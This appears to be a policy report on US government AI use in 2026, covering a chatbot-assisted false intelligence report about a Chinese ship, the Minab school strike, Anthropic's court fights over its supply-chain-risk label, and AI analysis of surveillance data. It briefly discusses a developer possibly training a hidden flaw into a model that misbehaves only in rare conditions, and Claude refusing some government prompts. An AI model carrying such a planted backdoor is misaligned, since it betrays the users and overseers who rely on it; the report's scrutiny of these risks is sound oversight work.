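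Judges hearing one of Anthropic's lawsuits in May treated the models' unpredictability as a reason to defer to the department. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." Unpredictability is also a reason to listen to the model's developers, who could warn the department about a newly discovered fault without having any power to stop an operation.

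A developer's main strength as a check on the military is that it understands the technology. But it may never learn of a troubling use, and it has no general right to the records. The main consequence it can impose is to stop supplying models, which might harm soldiers using them for legitimate work. Acting as a check can also hurt the company. Michael's memorandum justifying the supply chain designation listed the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation among the reasons for treating the company as a greater risk. Trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

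A company's refusal before signing can still give the public information that secret use would not. Anthropic and the department argued openly, so the public learned which limits were in dispute. OpenAI also published part of its contract to explain how its terms differed. These disclosures gave Congress something specific to consider.

Congress had made little progress on limits for military AI by late April, Axios reported, although advocates said interest was growing. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to enact a "five-second rule" that would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action. It also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the department awards a contract. Elected representatives would write these rules, which would apply to every supplier, unlike a single developer's usage policy.

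## A false intelligence report and a near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report, written with help from a chatbot, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN made this public on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Members of Congress have also linked AI to a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people, but AI's part in that is much less certain.

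### From a cargo list to a boarding party

CNN's sources described the following sequence, which Schuler (2026) summarizes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
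3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

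The whole account comes from anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is that person's guess about how China would have reacted.

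Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, responded to CNN's request for comment. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* points out that it is also unclear which model the analyst used, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst more likely used a government network, because typing classified intercepts into a public chatbot would itself have been a serious security breach. Nobody has publicly explained who reviewed the report before it circulated, or what made officials look at it again.

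### How a guess became a finding

Suppose an intercepted message mentions vacuum pumps, and a public database lists uranium enrichment as a use for some vacuum pumps. A chatbot might combine these and answer that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. In the chat window, the analyst can still see the question and any doubts the chatbot expressed. After AI has rewritten the answer under the usual headings, a commander sees a plain statement about nuclear equipment next to a reference to a real intercept. To catch the mistake, the commander or someone on the staff would have to read the intercept and notice that it doesn't mention enrichment, because confirming that the intercept exists would not be enough.

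A well-organized report used to be some evidence that a trained person had worked through the sources, because somebody had to write it. A model can produce the same format without that work. Later readers cannot tell whether a claim came from an intercept, the analyst or the model.

The analyst was best placed to catch the mistake, but people often trust AI too readily. Defense One (2026) reported that Wharton researchers found users of language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Trained intelligence analysts may be more careful than the average user, but they reportedly face growing pressure to use AI to issue reports faster.

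### The standards for intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies had rules to prevent this kind of mistake long before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish evidence from their own assumptions and judgments, explain their uncertainty, and consider alternatives. Directive 206 requires them to cite sources so that readers can trace important claims. A reviewer applying these standards to the ship report would have asked which source identified the cargo as nuclear and what else the cargo might be. Whether the report received such a review is not publicly known. An urgent report from a military command may get less scrutiny than an agency's finished assessment.

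A more specific rule, in the framework that accompanied President Biden's NSM-25, barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. President Trump did not rescind the framework until June 5, so it was probably still in force when the analyst wrote the report. But the report may not have been based "solely" on AI output, because the analyst had started from real intelligence about the ship. The framework's replacement, NSPM-11, contains no similar prohibition.

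Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, criticized the decision to revoke NSM-25 in a September letter about the ship and the school, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). But the revocation came three months after the school strike and probably after the ship incident, so it is a poor explanation for either. The senators also blamed the Department of Defense's January AI strategy, which came before both events.

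The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, just as none has eliminated human errors. A more realistic rule would require analysts to label each claim that came from a model and save the prompt and answer. The labels would become less useful if they appeared in nearly every report, since readers would soon ignore them.

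CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Officials said that different organizations use different tools under different safety rules. They also told CNN that the military had encountered other AI hallucinations. Outsiders cannot estimate how often this happens because they have no count of these errors or of all AI-assisted reports.

### The strike on the school in Minab

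On February 28, 2026, the first day of the air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports at least 165 deaths, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports over 170, mostly students.

On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account. Military Times reported that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school.

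AI played a large part in the wider campaign. Klare reports that senior officials said they had relied on the Maven software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The New York Times, Claude worked with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

Whether AI contributed to this mistake is disputed. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators identified two central failures, a missed analyst's note and computer systems that did not share information with one another. The Decoder's *The US military used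 AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays that report, adds that the military hopes AI will close such gaps. The three senators, however, cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

These accounts could all be partly right. If Maven used an old database entry, people had failed to update it and an AI system had relied on it. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger than the evidence that a model made its own mistake. A better model would not have helped unless it had access to the missing note or a recent image of the school.

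AI may have contributed indirectly by increasing the number of targets. The software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, helping the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had probably prepared many of these targets in advance, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. But checking more targets takes more people, and the military was losing some of the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. A letter to Hegseth from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cites an inspector general's May 2026 evaluation of that work and describes departures across the department.

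The attacker has the same legal duties whether a person or a program made the mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

### Who found out, and when

| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding | Had a preliminary finding of US responsibility by March 11 |
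| Congress | Senators cited press reports in September; any earlier classified briefing is not public | Lawmakers asked in March whether a human had verified the target, and were still waiting for an official explanation later that month |
| Inspectors general | Senators requested an investigation in September | Senators requested an investigation in September |
| Public | Learned from CNN on September 18, roughly three to six months later | Saw the damage almost immediately, and learned of the preliminary finding on March 11 |

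After the school strike, journalists could examine a ruined building, bodies and satellite images without the military's help. The canceled boarding left almost nothing for outsiders to see, and the public might never have heard of it without CNN's sources.

General reporting rules probably covered the ship incident. Federal law requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of "any significant intelligence failure". Department of Defense Directive 5148.13 also requires the department's components to report sensitive intelligence matters, including those that could damage foreign relations. It is not public whether anyone reported the incident through either channel, and it is unclear whether a separate rule required an AI incident report. Someone filing a report under the general rules might blame the analyst without recording the model, the prompt or the answer,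 which investigators would need to work out what went wrong. Medical error reports at Veterans Affairs had a similar gap.

A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A reporting requirement that applied only to contractors could miss a case like the ship if the developer could not see the analyst's exchange with the chatbot. The Senate defense bill from June would probably miss it too, because its incident reports concern autonomous weapons rather than chatbot errors such as misreading a cargo list.

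The three senators asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Access matters because Hegseth can legally stop some reviews that involve intelligence or operational plans. The senators also wanted investigators to look for other serious AI targeting failures unknown to the public. In October, two House Democrats also cited both events in a letter to the President.

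An inspector general can examine how the military chooses targets. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether strikes on suspected drug boats had followed the required six-phase targeting process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). By then the strikes had gone on for about eight months and killed nearly 200 people.

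### Whether human review worked

Defenders of the military's approach can point out that nobody boarded the ship. Such an operation takes time to prepare and passes through several people, any of whom may ask for the evidence, as someone did here.

American intelligence made a very similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none. A fair assessment would therefore compare AI-assisted analysts with analysts working without AI, who also make mistakes and may miss a real shipment while reading slowly through a backlog.

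However, the report had already passed its author and reached commanders who treated it as accurate. Officials discovered the error only after planes had taken off. It is unclear from CNN's account whether they found it through a routine check before every boarding or because one officer happened to be suspicious. If it was a routine check, the system worked, though later than it should have. Otherwise, the next false report may get through. An inspector general could probably find out which it was by interviewing the officials involved.

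A boarding party can turn back even when it is close to a ship, but a missile strike may leave much less time to correct a mistake. The reliable time to check the intelligence for a strike is therefore before it enters the target list. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told China's state-run Global Times that military AI becomes risky when speed takes priority over verification.

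## Two courts rule on the exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic challenged its exclusion from military work in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the company's designation as a supply chain risk. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The suits revealed much about how the Department of Defense chooses and tests frontier models, but neither court examined how the department had used one.

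### Two laws against tampering

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two laws when he excluded Anthropic in March. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, as recorded in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a public database of lawsuits.

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that the global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. A typical target would be a foreign company that sells the army a router with hidden code for copying messages. The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws are similar but define a supply chain risk differently.

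| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | The same, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Purchases covered | Technology for the department's national security systems | Information technology bought by an agency or used in its contracts |
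| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require advance notice, though the Constitution may | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had openly refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody accused it of hiding anything like the code in that router. Both courts therefore had to decide whether a law about tampering could apply to a supplier that publicly disagreed with its customer.

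### A four-page rationale

When a court reviews an agency's decision, it starts with the administrative record, the documents behind the decision. Lin called the record in this case "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth had announced the outcome one business day earlier. The only older document the government offered in support was a contractor's background report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks that Michael described.

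Michael gave both technical and personal reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company added new data. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, wanted a say in operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government soon dropped its main technical claim because it could not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company had no control over an installed model. On March 17, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, submitted a week later, omitted that claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by training a hidden flaw into it.

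That is a more reasonable worry, because a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in rare conditions that testers never try. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on its distrust of the company. The department also decides when to install a new version, and it did not show that its tests would miss a planted flaw.

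Michael's emails weakened that case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. The department may instead have seen the disputed contract term as the source of the risk and thought a deal would remove it. But the government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and a deal would not have prevented that.

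Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that a reorganization had given his office the job, but the department had not changed the regulation.

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that omitted this. The government called the department's procedural errors harmless, and Lin's ruling indicates that Congress did not ask for more information. The committees therefore knew about the designation within days, but not whether the department had considered simply buying another model, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

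### The same facts, read two ways

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They agreed with Lin on much of what had happened but drew different conclusions.

| Evidence | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals of government requests | A commercial version refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government work more than once |
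| An Anthropic executive's question about a military operation | One comment, after which Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and said it had no objection | A dispute that left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed |
| The two years before the dispute | The usage limits had not worried the department, so they do not explain the designation | Anthropic's advocacy had not led to retaliation, so it does not explain the exclusion |
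| Hegseth's post attacking Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" | Direct evidence of a wish to punish speech | Colorful language in a post about a contract |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not open positions on contract terms. She wrote that a company does not become a potential adversary when it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

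The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713. It emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, so Claude might refuse a task when the military needed it. This argument fits section 4713 better than the older law, because section 4713 does not require an adversary and its phrase "otherwise manipulate" can cover more than sabotage. At the hearing in May, Katsas also doubted that the current model's safety settled much, since AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

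Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. She had told Anthropic's side at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company, and she called the department's action "a spectacular overreach". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less idea of what counts as a risk. This uncertainty extends beyond Anthropic because all the major developers train their models to refuse some requests.

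The courts also disagreed about free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, but the government may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The timing cannot show which happened, because Amodei refused the department's term and criticized its position in the same public statement on February 26. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority's best evidence is the ultimatum of February 24, in which Hegseth demanded one contract term and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking.

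Because the evidence is so mixed, it matters which side has the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, Lin required the government to prove that it would have imposed it anyway. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, according to the passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

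Lin found that due process required the department to give Anthropic its reasons and a chance to respond before acting, because there was no evidence of an emergency. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the department's labeling of Hesai as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterward. Hegseth had allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests there was time to hear the company first, although removing a model from working systems takes time even when the danger is real.

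### How far to trust the department's judgment

Both courts said that judges should respect the executive's judgment on national security, but they gave it different weight. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. All three judges, including Henderson, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September, the majority concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse.

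Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but looked for evidence behind its claims. Her reasoning is more convincing on questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a company can switch off an installed model. The department has a stronger case for deference on predictions, such as whether a supplier will be dependable in the next war, because it would bear the consequences of a mistake. In its opening summary, the D.C. Circuit majority relied on such predictions and on Claude's built-in restrictions, not on a remote off switch.

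Thayer criticized Lin's ruling, and Thayer's think tank filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. But Thayer agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not be enough to end judicial review.

Lin's case was also broader, covering President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban. But Lin found the designation itself unlawful too, so the order and the ban explain only part of why the two courts ruled differently.

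### The position in December 2026

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Section 4713 allows the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation, the wider ban on contractors, and the orders that agencies such as State, Treasury and Energy issued to end their use of Claude. GSA has since offered civilian agencies a discount on Claude.

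A complete victory for Anthropic would not require the department to put Claude back on military networks, since Lin recognized that the department is free to choose its suppliers. The department had already moved most of its classified AI work to other models before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court does not appear to have answered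 the request by early December.

The government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final ruling.

### What the suits revealed

Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. The government then filed the full administrative record on the public docket, including three months of emails between Amodei and Michael. Anthropic's declarations describe how the department tests Claude before installing it. Michael had to defend his memo in sworn statements, and within weeks his most alarming claim no longer appeared. An inspector general might have found the same weaknesses, but probably not so quickly.

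Civilian agencies also reacted to the President's post, according to the record. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", explained as "[p]er POTUS" (the President). The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and Veterans Affairs suspended access a few days later. None of these agencies runs combat operations, and Lin found no evidence that such a broad ban was necessary for national security.

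The courts learned much less about what the military did with Claude. Lin's ruling does not name the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about or describe Claude's part in it. Both courts treated the incident as evidence about the supplier, so they did not have to decide whether the operation was lawful and had no reason to examine the prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic could not have supplied these, because it cannot see how the department uses its models.

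Anthropic sued because Hegseth announced the exclusion publicly and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. It could prove its injury and afford the litigation. But suppose an intelligence agency used a model to sort a charity worker's messages and wrongly connected her with a terrorist group. She might lose a visa or be questioned at every airport without learning that a model was involved.

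### Why secret uses rarely reach a judge

The charity worker's first problem would be standing, the rule that a person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury caused by the defendant. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They often spoke with people the government was likely to monitor, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or that interception was "certainly impending". It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

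The standing rule keeps judges from supervising government programs at the request of anyone who dislikes them. But in secret surveillance, the government holds the evidence a plaintiff needs. The Court accepted that its approach might leave nobody able to sue. It pointed to other safeguards, including a special surveillance court and the government's duty to notify people before using surveillance evidence against them in legal proceedings. That duty would not help the charity worker if the agency never brought a case against her.

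Even a plaintiff with standing may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military plane testing secret equipment asked for the accident report. The Court held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides, sometimes without reading the document, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

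News reports do not necessarily defeat the privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo Bay prisoner wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret site in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the site, but the Supreme Court held that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation and could harm relations with foreign intelligence services. By the same reasoning, CNN's report about the Chinese cargo ship would not by itself entitle anyone to the analyst's conversation with the chatbot.

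Both obstacles arose in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the National Security Agency. In 2021, a federal appeals court found that the foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of surveillance to keep arguing that it had standing to sue, largely because the government had disclosed so much about the program. The court still dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

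The Freedom of Information Act avoids the standing problem, because anyone can request an agency's records without showing an injury. But the Act has nine exemptions, and several could cover AI:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, such as intelligence sources and methods.
- Exemption 4 can protect a developer's confidential business information.
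- Exemption 5 can protect internal advice and drafts.
- Exemption 7 protects some law enforcement records, including certain investigative techniques.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal protected information. A requester can sue, but in national security cases judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's sworn explanation. Agencies are cautious because a foreign government that learned which intercepts were fed to a model could work out which of its communications were compromised. However, someone who does not know that a system exists will struggle to describe its records well enough for the agency to find them.

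### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A civilian case in New York examined in much more detail how officials had used a model. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that supports research, museums and archives, canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had helped choose which grants to cancel. The Authors Guild, several scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued.

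The grant holders had little trouble showing an injury, because they had received letters ending their funding. Nothing about the grants was classified. Their lawyers could use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

Discovery showed that a DOGE employee had put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The employee told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and keep its answer under 120 characters, but did not define DEI. One grant that ChatGPT linked to DEI was for replacing a museum's heating and cooling system. Because the prompt and answers had survived, the lawyers could compare ChatGPT's reasons with the grants and question the employee about them.

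In July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of some grants, finding that the government had probably discriminated against the recipients' viewpoints. In May 2026, she ruled that the mass cancellation was unconstitutional. The grant holders won under ordinary constitutional law, without a special rule about AI, but the chat records helped show how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

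The cancellation letters had not mentioned ChatGPT. The grant holders sued because they had lost their funding, and learned about the chatbot during the lawsuit. Applicants whom an agency ranked last without telling them might never have had a reason to ask whether it had used one.

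## AI searches of Americans' data

Under an "any lawful use" clause, surveillance law sets the limits on surveillance. That law mainly governs how agencies collect information about Americans and when employees may search it. It puts fewer limits on how thoroughly an agency can analyze what it already holds. Two especially large stores of this information are the messages agencies intercept under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the records they buy from companies.

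### Messages collected under Section 702

Congress passed FISA in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, as Goitein (2026) recounted in Senate testimony. The law generally requires the government to get an order, much like a warrant, from a special court before intercepting the communications of someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications for foreign intelligence without individual orders if the targets appear to be abroad.

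Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American cables and companies. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) copies messages in transit and how the government compels American companies to hand over stored ones. The collected messages include any that targets exchanged with Americans, and the NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center can search those too.

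Before searching, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose search terms that are not too broad, and record a justification based on facts. Agencies must also delete irrelevant information about Americans and usually mask their names in reports. Judges disagree about whether searching for an American's messages requires a warrant. The surveillance court has consistently held that it does not. A federal appeals court in New York suggested in 2019 that it might, and a trial judge later found that certain searches in the same case had required one. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses the case.

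Section 702 expired in June 2026, but agencies are still collecting data under the program and can do so until March 17, 2027, because the surveillance court had already approved it for another year. *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash* (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were close to a long-term renewal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Seven Republicans then joined nearly all Democrats to block the renewal. The House left for a recess on June 11 without passing even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

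In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, opposed any renewal without major reforms.

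### Records bought from companies

Agencies also buy data that Americans have shared with private companies, such as browsing histories and the phone locations that weather apps record. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that agencies need only a purchasing contract for this, not a warrant or court order.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the FBI had needed a warrant to obtain months of a suspect's location records from phone companies. The Court did not decide whether the government also needs a warrant to buy such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required one for purchases. It also said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search location data from devices in the United States. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*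 urges Congress to update that figure.

The law has changed little since. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* (2026) reported in July that the Supreme Court had just closed off one warrantless surveillance tool but that a significant loophole remained. In April, during debate on Section 702, a senator had urged colleagues to close the "data broker loophole", saying they would not get another chance that year (Congressional Record, 2026).

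A third source of Americans' messages is spying abroad under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. The expiry of Section 702 did not affect this collection, and the surveillance court does not approve the procedures for it.

### From scattered records to one profile

Suppose a data broker's file shows that a phone is at a house in Ohio every night and at a mosque every Tuesday evening. Property records give the homeowner's name. Browsing records show searches about asylum law, and an intercepted message from a cousin in Jordan mentions a family debt. An analyst would need a good reason to spend days assembling these facts about one person, but a frontier model could do it for everyone in the file if the agency let it combine the data.

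One reason Amodei gave for Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance was that AI profiling can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of someone's life.

According to *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026), models could also weaken two of the protections in Section 702's procedures. One is masking, which replaces an American's name in an intelligence report with a label such as "USP1." The report might still mention that USP1 is a nurse in Toledo who flew to Amman in March. An analyst who wants the name must normally make a formal request, which the agency logs. A model might work out the name from those details and purchased travel records, without a request.

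The other protection is the five-year limit on keeping data that nobody has reviewed and found potentially useful. A model can review far more messages than people can. Analysts may also mark more messages as useful because a model might later find a connection in them. The limit would then apply to much less data.

Patel's argument is about what the models make possible. Finding out how often this happens, if at all, would require access to agencies' classified systems.

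### When a model's reading counts as a query

Agencies' procedures define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve collected information. In 2023, the NSA added an exception for "processing", which includes "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". The exception does not cover showing information to a person. It also does not cover software that uses the information for an investigation or analysis without human involvement.

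The surveillance court approved the change, reasoning that the threat to privacy arises when a person or an algorithm inspects or uses the information. One of its examples was software that automatically adds an American to a no-fly list. In 2024, the court approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst submits a query.

The public versions of these rulings do not reveal whether the tools use language models. The Texas Law Review note says they probably resemble modern search engines, which use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The engine converts the user's question in the same way and finds the documents with the most similar numbers. If that is right, a model may already have processed every message in a database before anyone searches it.

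The table applies the court's reasoning to a frontier model.

| What the model does | Probable treatment | Record the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and labels messages as they arrive | Processing | No justification for each message |
| Finds messages for an analyst who typed an American's email address | Query about an American | The address and the analyst's justification |
| Answers a question that names nobody, using an American's messages | Query, but possibly not counted as one about an American | The question and the justification, but not necessarily the American's name |
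| Puts someone on a watch list by itself | Use of the data, so not exempt as processing | A justification written before the search |

Patel gives the example of an analyst who asks a model who is organizing a protest. The model could identify someone whose messages never contain the word "protest" and whose name nobody typed. An auditor reading the log could still notice that the question had an improper purpose, but would also need the model's answer to learn which Americans the search had exposed.

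The Texas Law Review note argues that current AI cannot justify a query in advance without first looking at the protected data, so a human analyst must start every search. That leaves open whether the analyst's one justification can cover the fifty follow-up searches an AI agent might make. If the agency logs only the analyst's first question, nobody can later check the follow-up searches.

Much simpler software has already caused this kind of problem. The FBI had a menu that let agents narrow their search results to particular people, and the bureau did not treat each use as a new query. The Justice Department shut the tool down in 2024. The FBI then used a similar tool, and the NSA and CIA had their own, according to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance.

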